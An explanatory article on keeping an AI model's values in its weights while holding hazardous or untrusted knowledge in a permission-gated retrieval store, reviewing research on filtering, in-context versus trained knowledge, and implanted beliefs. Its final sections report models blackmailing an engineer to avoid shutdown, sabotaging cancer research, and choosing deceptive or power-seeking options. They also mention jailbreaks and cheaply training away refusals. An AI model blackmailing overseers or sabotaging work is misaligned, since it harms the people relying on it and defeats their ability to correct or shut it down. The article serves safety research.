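# Keeping values in a model's weights and hazardous or untrusted knowledge in retrievable context

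## What is the proposal, and why separate values from knowledge?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. What it writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. The context is all the text the model is given, including the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, and any documents or search results added by other software. A model can name the capital of Peru because training stored that fact in its weights, and researchers call this kind of knowledge parametric knowledge. To report what a committee decided last Tuesday, the model needs the minutes in its context.

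Some researchers would like developers to use this division deliberately. Developers would train good conduct and general skill into the weights, and keep dangerous or doubtful material in separate documents that the model can search only with permission.

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Grammar, chemistry, gossip and the habit of checking arithmetic all enter the weights in the same way. *Co-LMLM* (2026), which describes a model that looks facts up in a database, notes that ordinary pretraining does not separate knowledge from skill, either in how the model acquires them or in how the weights represent them. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations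 and on judgments about which of two answers is better, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he was surprised by how quickly a little training on conversations changes a model's style while the model "keeps all the knowledge from pre-training".

The first stage of training is much larger than the second. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their experimental models on about 550 billion tokens of general text, then on about 4 billion tokens of conversations, with a further round of training on paired answers. If a model learns a hazardous detail in the first stage, the second mostly teaches it not to mention it.

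Retrieval changes the context instead. The documents sit in a store, an external collection that software can search. When a user asks a question, the software finds the relevant entries and copies them into the context, and the model can draw on them when it answers. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It doesn't change the weights, so once the conversation ends the model no longer has the passages, and the next user gets the same model as before (unless the developer later trains on the transcript).

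### Facts, skills and values

The proposal must distinguish between facts, skills and values, all of which a model can be said to "know". It is a fact that influenza has an RNA genome, while designing an experiment with proper controls is a skill. A model's values here are its lasting tendencies in what it will do, refuse, say and aim for, such as declining to help poison a reservoir or admitting that it has no answer.

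*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, posted on LessWrong by the researcher Stephen Casper (scasper, 2023), sets out a research agenda for models that lack the capabilities their job does not require. The essay at first listed only facts and tendencies as things to remove. Thomas Kwa replied that GPT-4's knowledge of coding is neither, since it does not reduce to a list of facts and yet seems possible to remove. Casper then added skills as a third category.

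Another reader, RogerDearnaley, explained why the difference matters when choosing training data. The blueprint for an atomic bomb is a body of facts, so a developer can leave it out. Deceit is harder to remove because recognizing deception and practicing it are separate but overlapping skills. Dearnaley could not see how to filter the training text to damage a model's ability to deceive without also damaging its ability to recognize deception. A model needs to recognize deception, if only to be suspicious of users who make up a story about a dead grandmother to get past its refusals.

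A retrieval store can hold facts and written procedures, such as a laboratory protocol, but not the practiced judgment needed to carry them out. Skills therefore stay in the weights. Many of them are as useful for harm as for good, so only the model's values, or someone monitoring its use, can guard against misuse.

### The four parts

Put together, the proposal runs as follows.

1. The developer keeps chosen material out of training. This may be hazardous knowledge, meaning precise information that could help someone cause serious harm, or untrusted text, whose truth, origin or influence on the model the developer cannot vouch for.
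2. The developer trains the model's values, along with its general skills, on what remains.
3. The excluded material goes into a store outside the model.
4. The store opens by permission. A search returns restricted entries only to users or tasks with clearance for them.

Developers already practice the first part, which researchers call data filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the pretraining data for a model that anyone can download, according to company documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

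Suppose a developer wants one biology assistant to serve both a student revising for an exam and a vetted laboratory that works on vaccines. The developer begins by grading the biology in the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels for pathogen data, based on how much training on each type would add to a model's worrying capabilities. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, identifies a narrow top set, a minute share of biomedical knowledge, to exclude from training, and treats a much broader set of ordinary biology as safe. The developer therefore keeps material on cell division, the immune system and the history of smallpox, and removes a few operational details about dangerous pathogens.

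Next the developer trains the assistant to explain patiently, flag uncertainty, refuse to help with harm, and say plainly when a question calls for material it does not have. The developer puts the excluded documents in the store, each labeled with its author, date and level of restriction. These labels are useful in themselves. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that knowledge in the weights loses its connection to its source and conditions, so nobody can cite it, audit it or cleanly retract it. If a protocol in the store turns out to be wrong, the developer can remove it by deleting one entry.

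The student asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system. The model answers from its weights, perhaps with a page retrieved from an open textbook. If the student asks about restricted material, the search returns nothing restricted, and the model can offer only the general principle. A scientist at the laboratory asks about a containment procedure for a virus that her team is licensed to handle. The software checks her credentials and adds the relevant entry to the context, and the model uses its ordinary skill in biology to explain the procedure and adapt it to her equipment.

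Both of them are using the same weights. With filtering alone the developer would have to train a second model for the laboratory, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* observes of much the same case, and for the largest models the cost would be prohibitive. (*BioTIER* is stricter than this imaginary developer. It would admit biosecurity specialists to the top set only after in-depth vetting, and then for the purpose of testing what a model can still do once the safeguards are in place.)

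### Two motives

Two worries motivate this design, and the more familiar one is misuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The usual safeguards are training the model to refuse and running classifiers, separate programs that screen the questions and answers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe both as behavioral layers on top of knowledge the model still has. A jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get around the refusals, gives access to that knowledge.

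Someone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals. *Deep forgetting and unlearning for safely scoped LLMs* cites experiments in which as few as ten training examples undid a model's safety training. The risk is greatest for models with downloadable weights because, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) stresses, anyone can modify them and the developer cannot monitor what happens next. If a model never learned the hazardous knowledge, it cannot recite it even when jailbroken or stolen. A thief who copies the weights also does not get the store that holds this knowledge, provided the developer keeps the two apart.

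The other worry is that training on some text may shape a model's character. Alex Turner argued in his 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that pretraining a powerful model on predictions that powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. Such predictions appear in science fiction, commentary and AI safety research. Chen, Tucker and colleagues raise both worries in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Their experiment removed information about weapons to reduce misuse, but they suggest that also removing papers on how an AI might scheme or sabotage could leave a model less capable of such behaviors and "less inclined to engage in them in the ...".

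These motives lead to different designs. To prevent misuse, the gate has to keep certain people from a small amount of technical material. The material that might influence the model is bulkier and mostly public. A filter that Tice and colleagues built for text about AI or menacing non-human minds flagged more than 9 percent of their pretraining data. People can safely read a novel about a murderous computer, so the model's access to it would depend on the task, not on who is asking.

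The biology assistant's developer might also hold back stories in which laboratory AIs deceive the scientists they work for. A student writing about science fiction could ask for one without harming anyone, but the developer would want to know whether the assistant behaves differently after reading the story.

Developers can also counter influence by adding training text, a remedy that has no counterpart for misuse. Tice and colleagues found that training on text about AI affected models' conduct, but that adding stories of well-behaved AI systems helped more than removing the existing text. A developer who cared only about influence might therefore decide not to build a store at all.

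### Where the idea comes from

The closest thing to a complete early statement of the proposal is a forum comment, as no single canonical paper sets out the whole idea. Replying to scasper, RogerDearnaley wrote that a small fraction of information is best filtered out of the training set, and that if a model occasionally needs such data, the developer should supply it by retrieval "when needed and authorized". This covers filtering, storage and permission, but only for facts. For conduct, RogerDearnaley favored something close to the opposite, which was to leave examples of bad behavior in the pretraining data, label them as bad, and have the finished model imitate the good ones. The comment therefore addresses misuse, but extending the proposal to training data's influence on a model's conduct requires a separate argument.

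The parts of the proposal have separate histories. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, distinguished explicit facts, which can be stored in an external memory, from the implicit knowledge in a network's weights. One attraction was that models would not have to keep growing to hold more facts. Efficiency still drives much of the work on external stores. *A Technique of Pure Reason* predicts models that reason well and know less, with the rest "bolted on" through tools. Karpathy published a similar idea a few weeks later under the name "cognitive core".

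The case for withholding dangerous text developed separately. *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposed leaving offensive cybersecurity and the biology relevant to making lethal pathogens out of the most advanced models. Specialists who wanted the missing knowledge could train their own narrow models, rather than retrieve it from a store. The permission check most closely resembles work in biosecurity and work by Roland and colleagues, who grant access to one capability at a time by switching parts of the weights on and off. The proposal thus combines ideas from several sources, and much of the evidence about it comes from experiments that tested one component for another purpose.

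### What has to be true

The proposal works only if the knowledge kept out of the weights can be separated from everything else. A reader of *On excluding dangerous information from training* objected that a model ignorant of cybersecurity would write insecure code. The author replied that safe programming requires knowing the common bugs and how to avoid them, but very little about how to exploit them, and the reader agreed. Separation may be harder in biology. In the discussion of Casper's essay, a commenter called aog noted that a model might piece together hazardous knowledge from many innocuous texts, such as ordinary textbooks. Anthropic concedes that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

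Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the weights also achieves little if the model can easily work out the missing details, an attacker can easily train them back in, or an ordinary web search returns the same page that the store restricts. The permission check must also identify the user correctly, since someone with a borrowed login could otherwise open the store.

The model must also be able to use what it reads, so its general skill has to survive the removal of the facts. The Stanford survey warned that models relying on external retrieval may not learn to generalize as well as models that have to compress what they learn. This requirement conflicts with Casper's view that a model stripped of knowledge useful for bioterrorism should ideally be unable to help a would-be attacker even with the relevant papers in its context. The vetted laboratory needs a model that can use such papers, but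 that model would be equally useful to anyone else who supplied them.

The influence motive also requires that training on a text affect a model's values more than merely reading it does. If training on the text does no damage, this motive gives no reason to withhold it. If reading does as much damage as training, keeping the text in a separate store only delays the damage until the model retrieves it. The model's values must also hold up when it reads the text. When the laboratory's search succeeds, the assistant sees the documents left out of its training for the first time, and it has to judge a request about them with values it formed on other material.

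## How does knowledge held in weights differ from knowledge read in context?

When the biology assistant explains how a vaccine works, a reader can't tell whether the explanation came from the model's weights or from a retrieved page. The two work differently inside the model, which affects how long the knowledge lasts, how easily a developer can find or remove it, and what the model can work out from it.

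### How training stores a fact

Most large language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. A network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then multiplies each vector by large matrices of weights.

Suppose the training text includes "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", an invented fact like those used in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024). After reading up to "is", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to make "Copperton" more probable, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. After enough repetitions, the vector that the model builds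 from "capital", "Andoria" and "is" causes the last layer to favor "Copperton". Many researchers picture the MLP as a lookup table whose first matrix recognizes patterns and whose second supplies what usually goes with them. Others doubt that a fact is stored in one place like this, and think it is spread across much of the network.

What training stores may also be less than a fact. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several models, meaning that they trained finished models a little further, on 20 pairs of invented facts. One version of the training text stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings. Another version conveyed it indirectly: a passage gave colors to several cities, Copperton among them, and then named the color of Andoria's capital. After training on the plain text, the models found "Copperton" about as likely after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is". They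 had learned that the words go together and little more. The indirect text broke up that pairing, so the models had to learn the relation itself. These are the scores of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, on questions about the facts:

| Type of question | Accuracy after plain statements (%) | Accuracy after indirect text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
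| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The researchers then undid the weight changes one layer at a time. The word pairings depended mainly on the middle layers, and the more usable knowledge on the lowest third. A model with a perfect score on the simple question may therefore be unable to do anything else with the fact.

### How attention reads a fact from the context

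Now suppose the sentence about Andoria is in a retrieved passage and the user asks for the capital. The attention step computes query, key and value vectors for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the current vector. When the model is about to answer, the current query matches the key at "Copperton", because earlier layers have marked that token as following "capital city of Andoria". Attention then adds the value at "Copperton", which encodes the name, to the current vector, and the model outputs the name.

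The weights that do this work for any country and any city, including ones never mentioned in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, suggest that this generality is why models learn to read from context before they learn to recall from weights. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people and tested the models every 100 steps. When each training document described its people twice in different words, the models first learned to look up a birthday in the preceding text, and only later to recall birthdays unaided. When each document gave a fact only once, looking back never helped with the next prediction, and the models did not learn to read from context.

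### Permanence, cost and control

A fact trained into a model's weights remains after the conversation ends, unlike a retrieved passage, but it takes far more text to put there. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 generated documents to implant a single false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, whereas one passage can be enough with retrieval. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from supplied material, says that further training is expensive and can make a model forget other things.

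When a fact is used often, keeping it in the weights takes less computation than retrieving it, because the model has to process a retrieved passage every time someone needs the fact. Recalling it from the weights takes no extra computation. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) surveys compromises, such as compressing a document into a short sequence of vectors or training a small add-on set of weights for it. It also cites an earlier comparison in which retrieval consistently supplied facts better than fine-tuning on raw text, though that comparison didn't include training on worked questions and answers.

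A retrieval store can be as large as the developer likes, but the model can read only as much of it at once as fits in its context, and performance can suffer well before the context is full. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in context, partly because longer contexts caused interference. Models are pretrained on trillions of tokens but retain rare facts poorly.

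Knowledge in the context is much easier to inspect, as well as to delete, than knowledge in the weights. A developer can read every word of the context, but can only find out what the weights hold by questioning the model, which can give misleading answers, or by studying its internal activity.

### Reversed facts

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on a fact in one word order usually could not recall it in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on short statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts for each word order and wrote each fact in 30 ways. When the description came first in training, as in that example, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 percent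 of the time. When the name came first, the model gave the right name no higher probability, given the description, than a random name. Larger models, more data and added paraphrases did not help.

The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 percent. Berglund and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. A model can easily reverse a statement that is in its context.

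A model that can't name a hazardous agent when given its properties may still list the properties when given the name, so a test for hazardous knowledge has to include questions in both directions.

Later work explains the failure and partly repairs it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training on the forward relation fills one block of a weight matrix and leaves the block needed for the reverse at zero. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied related remedies and found signs that the repaired models store the two directions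 as separate entries rather than as one fact. If that holds more widely, a developer who removes one direction may leave the other in the weights.

### The same facts, trained and shown

GPT-3's failure might have come from the particular facts or from the way Berglund's team trained it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison using facts made from nonsense words, so that nothing from pretraining could help. A model might learn that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then have to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The researchers either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on documents containing the facts or put all or a large sample of those documents in its context.

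On Berglund's celebrity dataset, the model scored almost perfectly when the facts were in context and close to zero after fine-tuning. Context had a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons and a clear one on syllogisms, where the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from two statements about glon. The richest dataset described 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Context had a moderate advantage on this dataset but almost none on the hardest questions, which were about categories for which training gave only the parent category. The fine-tuned model also got some reversals right on this dataset, and may have done so by association, because the articles contained many related facts.

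Weights can hold these inferences if the training data includes them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents in context and write out what followed from them, including reversals, then added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset worked as well as reading the documents in context, and often better. The main experiments used only one model, though. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of it did worse with the documents in context than after fine-tuning without the added text. The advantage of context seems to depend on the model being capable enough to use it well.

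Newer models show a similar gap when they have to chain facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their written reasoning turned off. A two-hop question might ask where a book's author was born, which requires finding the author and then the birthplace. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains, the models answered at least 94 percent of questions correctly for chains of up to three hops. When they had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37 to 64 percent for two hops and at most 12 percent for four or more, although they knew every fact individually.

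Models are also limited in how well they can reason over facts supplied in context. At six hops, with invented names, Kimi answered 29 percent of questions correctly and the other two models fell to chance. Supplying the same facts under their real names, so that the models could also draw on memory, raised accuracy to between 36 and 71 percent.

Recall sometimes fails because the model finds the intermediate fact but doesn't use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of internal activity in which the model correctly identified the linking person or place, but its later layers often didn't use it. The ability to chain facts without writing out the steps also develops late in training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to give a year that depended on a person the question didn't name. Of the models tested, only transformers with 8 billion weights,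 trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent accuracy, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

A model that can write out its reasoning can get around this by recalling the first fact, writing it down, and then reading it back from its own context. Low scores on silent chaining are therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine hazardous facts it already holds.

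### Facts that nobody wrote down

Over thousands of examples, training can teach a model a fact that no single document states. This advantage over reading in context matters a great deal for data filtering. Researchers call the ability out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data but not in the context when the model answers.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave only a noisy distance or direction between a known city and a place with a name such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden place, and the model saw about 5,000 examples for each of five such places. Afterward it could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there, with no distances in its context and without writing out any reasoning. In another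 task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of an unknown function and could then write the function's definition in code.

When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the examples in the context, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks and failed almost completely on the city task. Lampinen and colleagues got an apparently opposite result, but they asked models to rearrange a few explicit statements. In the city task, each statement was nearly useless alone, and fine-tuning could use far more of them than GPT-3.5's context could hold. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks to showcase what training could do, did not try to tune the in-context version, and did not let the model reason in writing about the examples.

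The hidden city stands for a dangerous fact that a developer has cut from the training data while leaving scattered hints. The experiment shows a mechanism by which the worry about innocuous textbooks could come true, but it doesn't show that ordinary pretraining would reconstruct a laboratory protocol. Even with 5,000 examples that all bore directly on one hidden answer, the method was unreliable, and a protocol has many parts. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so a filter that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

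Models can also learn during training which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from a source when other training data supported its claims than when it contradicted them. Untrusted text in a training set may therefore do less damage if the rest of the data shows that it is unreliable, but a developer would need to know that this is the case.

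### When memory and context disagree

Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a disinfectant needs ten minutes to work, but a newer document in the store gives thirty. The developer wants the model to follow the document. If the document came from an anonymous website, the developer might want the model to rely on what it learned in pretraining instead.

Whether a model follows its memory or its context when they conflict depends partly on small features of its training data. When the biographies that Kim and colleagues used were free of errors, their models always followed the context, even against facts they had learned well. The researchers then made 1 percent of the details wrong in the earlier paragraphs, which the models could copy from. These models followed the context early in training, then shifted to memory as their recall became more accurate. Copying was now slightly unreliable,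 so recall was more reliable for people the model had learned about.

That shift weakened the models' ability to read facts from context. By the end of training, they could do so for unfamiliar people only 31.5 percent of the time. The researchers restored most of this ability, raising the rate to 84 percent, by making some people common in the data and most of them rare, as on the web. The rare people kept context useful throughout training. The resulting models relied on memory for well-known people and on context for obscure ones. Developers who remove all repetition and inconsistency from their data may therefore weaken the ability to read from context, which a retrieval system needs.

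Post-training can quickly shift a model from relying on its memory to relying on its context. When a passage contradicted what it had learned, Pythia-6.9B, an open model, followed its memory 87 percent of the time and the passage 5 percent. After Kim and colleagues trained it on examples of following instructions, it followed its memory 18 percent of the time and the passage 78 percent. OLMo-7B, another open model, went from following its memory 55 percent of the time to 21 percent, and from following the passage 39 percent of the time to 72 percent. This shift helps developers who use retrieved documents to correct what a model has learned, but it also makes the model more vulnerable to false documents.

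Training can also improve reading while weakening recall somewhat. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training a model on rewritten public documents, with questions it could not answer from memory. Scores on a test of long-document understanding rose from 62.6 to 69.8, while scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 18.7.

The model also seems to have something like a switch between answering from the context and answering from its weights. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B false statements such as "The capital of France is London", along with an instruction to follow or ignore the context. They compared runs that differed only in the instruction, copied pieces of internal activity from one to the other, and found a single direction in the activity at layer 16. A direction is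 a weighted combination of the numbers in a vector, so the model's position along it is one number. When they removed the instruction and set that number to 6, the model tended to answer London, and at −6 it tended to answer Paris.

Their score counted a question only if the model got both answers right. In the model they had fine-tuned for the task, turning the switch scored 83 percent and written instructions scored 95 percent. The same direction scored 73 percent in the standard version of the model, without that fine-tuning, and the researchers found comparable directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral models. The switch worked best when the model could copy the answer straight from the passage. It's less clear what it does when the passage supplies only one step in a longer argument, as a technical protocol usually would.

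### How firmly a model holds what it is told

A model can follow a passage without accepting it as true. Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a false claim: stating it in the prompt, editing selected weights directly, and training the model on synthetic documents. Their 24 false claims ranged from minor news that never happened to gravity following an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

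They used "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks and kept to it when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. For the claim about cake, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets.

Prompting and document training both passed the tests of use, except on the most absurd claims, while direct editing mostly failed. Prompting and training differed when the researchers challenged the claims. They told the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for an answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the trained models mostly kept it and sometimes defended it with details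 from the synthetic documents. Letting a trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

Evidence from the model's internal activity is more mixed. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a statement was true. These classified most of the false claims as true, whether the model had learned them from a prompt or from training on documents. A stricter classifier, built to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones from document training.

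This favors retrieval for untrusted text, since a model can more easily drop a false claim it has read than one it has trained on. But the protection depends on someone raising a doubt, and until then the prompted model wrote its oven code for 450°F. The result may also apply less well to material that the developer filtered out of training. A model told that cakes bake at 450°F has still learned 350°F from training, whereas an assistant that has never learned anything about a restricted protocol has less to help it notice that a retrieved version is wrong. The experiments also implanted isolated facts, so they don't show whether values learned in training are equally hard to dislodge.

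### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Weights and context are less distinct mathematically than they have seemed so far. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that a passage in context has the same effect on a transformer layer as a small, temporary change to the layer's weights.

Take the token that the model is processing. Let **a** be the vector that comes out of the attention step when the passage is absent, and **a**′ the vector when it is present. The difference, **d** = **a**′ − **a**, is what the passage contributes. The next step multiplies the vector by W, the first weight matrix of the MLP. To get the same result without the passage, add this to W:

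ΔW = (W**d**) **a**ᵀ / ‖**a**‖²

Here **a**ᵀ is **a** written as a row, and ‖**a**‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiplying ΔW by **a** gives W**d**, so (W + ΔW)**a** equals W**a**′. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, ΔW is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and W has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 0). The attention step gives **a** = (1, 1) without the passage and **a**′ = (3, 1) with it, so the difference is **d** = (2, 0).

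- With the passage, the layer computes W**a**′ = (5, 6).
- For the patch, W**d** = (2, 4) and ‖**a**‖² = 2, so ΔW has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- The patched matrix has the rows (2, 3) and (4, 2). Multiplied by the original **a** = (1, 1), it also gives (5, 6).

Now take another token, for which the attention step gives (1, 0) without the passage and (1, 1) with it. The correct result is (3, 2), but the patched matrix gives (2, 4), so this token needs its own patch.

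Real transformers also add each layer's input back to its output, so a vector in the MLP must be corrected too. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to current model designs, including those with many layers, in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They tested it on Google's Gemma 3 by removing the prompt and patching the weights again for each token. Apart from small numerical errors, the patched model produced the same text as the original model with the prompt.

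The model never computes or stores ΔW, and its actual weights don't change. Dherin and colleagues therefore call the update implicit. It describes a different calculation that would produce the same output. The update changes from token to token, so a passage is not generally equivalent to one fixed edit that a developer could save. The researchers approximated such an edit by averaging over many tokens, but only in a single-layer model trained on simple numerical problems.

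The result also does not make reading a passage equivalent to training on it. Under the theorem, some weight change reproduces the passage's effect, but it need not be the change that training on the passage would make. The implicit updates closely tracked those of fine-tuning in the paper's numerical experiments, yet Lampinen's and Slocum's comparisons show that a language model can behave quite differently after reading a passage than after training on it. Nor does the theorem guarantee that every possible weight change can be reproduced by a prompt.

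The theorem applies to any text in the context, whether a table of melting points, an instruction or a story about a deceitful machine. This is a difficulty for the proposal. Nothing in the mathematics limits a retrieved document to supplying facts, so keeping values in the weights does not by itself protect them from the document's influence.

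## Does what a model learns in training change its values?

The case for keeping untrusted text out of training assumes that such text can change a model's values. In pretraining, a model encounters many kinds of characters, and post-training then teaches it to answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Novels about murderous computers in the pretraining data would do no harm if post-training completely determined how the assistant behaves, but if it leaves gaps, the model may fill them with what it learned earlier about how AIs behave.

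Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers did not intend and would not want. Most experiments on whether training changes a model's values alter part of the training text and count how often the model then behaves in misaligned ways.

### Pretraining with more and less text about AI

Tice and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion weights whose pretraining differed only in what it included about AI.

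- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or described other non-human minds doing harm, and repeated some of the remaining text to make up the length.
- The bad-examples model read the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high.
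- The good-examples model read the ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AI systems faced the same situations and behaved well.

Other language models wrote the synthetic documents as news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction. Each document was also meant to explain why the AI had not taken the other course of action.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered one good and one bad option. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from testers. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so those questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For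 the last two columns, the instructions described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Model | Before post-training, covered situations | Before post-training, new situations | After post-training, covered situations | After post-training, new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
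| Good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Filtered, with good examples | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. Before post-training, removing it cut the rate of bad choices in covered situations from 45 to 31 percent, while keeping it and adding good examples cut the rate to 9 percent. Giving all the models the same post-training narrowed the differences, but the model trained on good examples kept most of its advantage.

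Once a model had the good examples, filtering lowered the rate by only one or two points after post-training. When the instructions didn't describe the model, the version with both treatments did no better (15.6 percent) than the version with good examples alone (13.2 percent). Tice and colleagues judged that gains this small did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful text.

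Before post-training, the bad examples made the model slightly worse, and only in the situations they covered. After post-training, the model trained on them chose badly less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in post-training. The timing seems to matter. When they added the bad examples only in the last tenth of pretraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the rate of bad choices before post-training rose to 67 and 74 percent, respectively. After post-training, it was still above 42 percent in both cases, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

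This experiment can't show how much hostile fiction alone affects a model, because the researchers made their filter deliberately broad. It caught, for example, a news report about a public discussion of military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. The filtered model therefore lacked knowledge of AI in general, and its answers on personality tests were closer to random than the unfiltered model's.

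The post-training also matched the test poorly, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down. Post-training on those topics might have erased more of the difference. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that another team trained for general use, chose the bad option in 7.7 percent of covered situations under the same instructions, less often than the good-examples model. The two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but OLMo 2's score suggests that good examples in pretraining aren't the only way to get a low rate.

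Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and a model's choice between two written options is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools on a long task. Still, the effects lasted when the researchers trained the finished models further on Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed close to where post-training had left them.

### Anthropic on stories about hostile AI

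Anthropic reached a similar view from a failure in its own models. In 2025 its researchers tested models from several developers in fictional workplaces where a model could protect itself or its goals by acting unethically. In up to 96 percent of trials, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer post on the company's research blog, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behavior. They concluded that post-training had mostly just failed to prevent it. The safety training at the time consisted largely of chat conversations, whereas the test had the model working on its own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it had learned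 in pretraining to expect of an AI in such a story. They write that it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. In a post on X, which Gulf News quotes in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online*, the company put the blame more broadly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had another name than when it was called Claude. The safety training therefore seems to have changed the model's idea of the character "Claude" more than its general idea of an AI.

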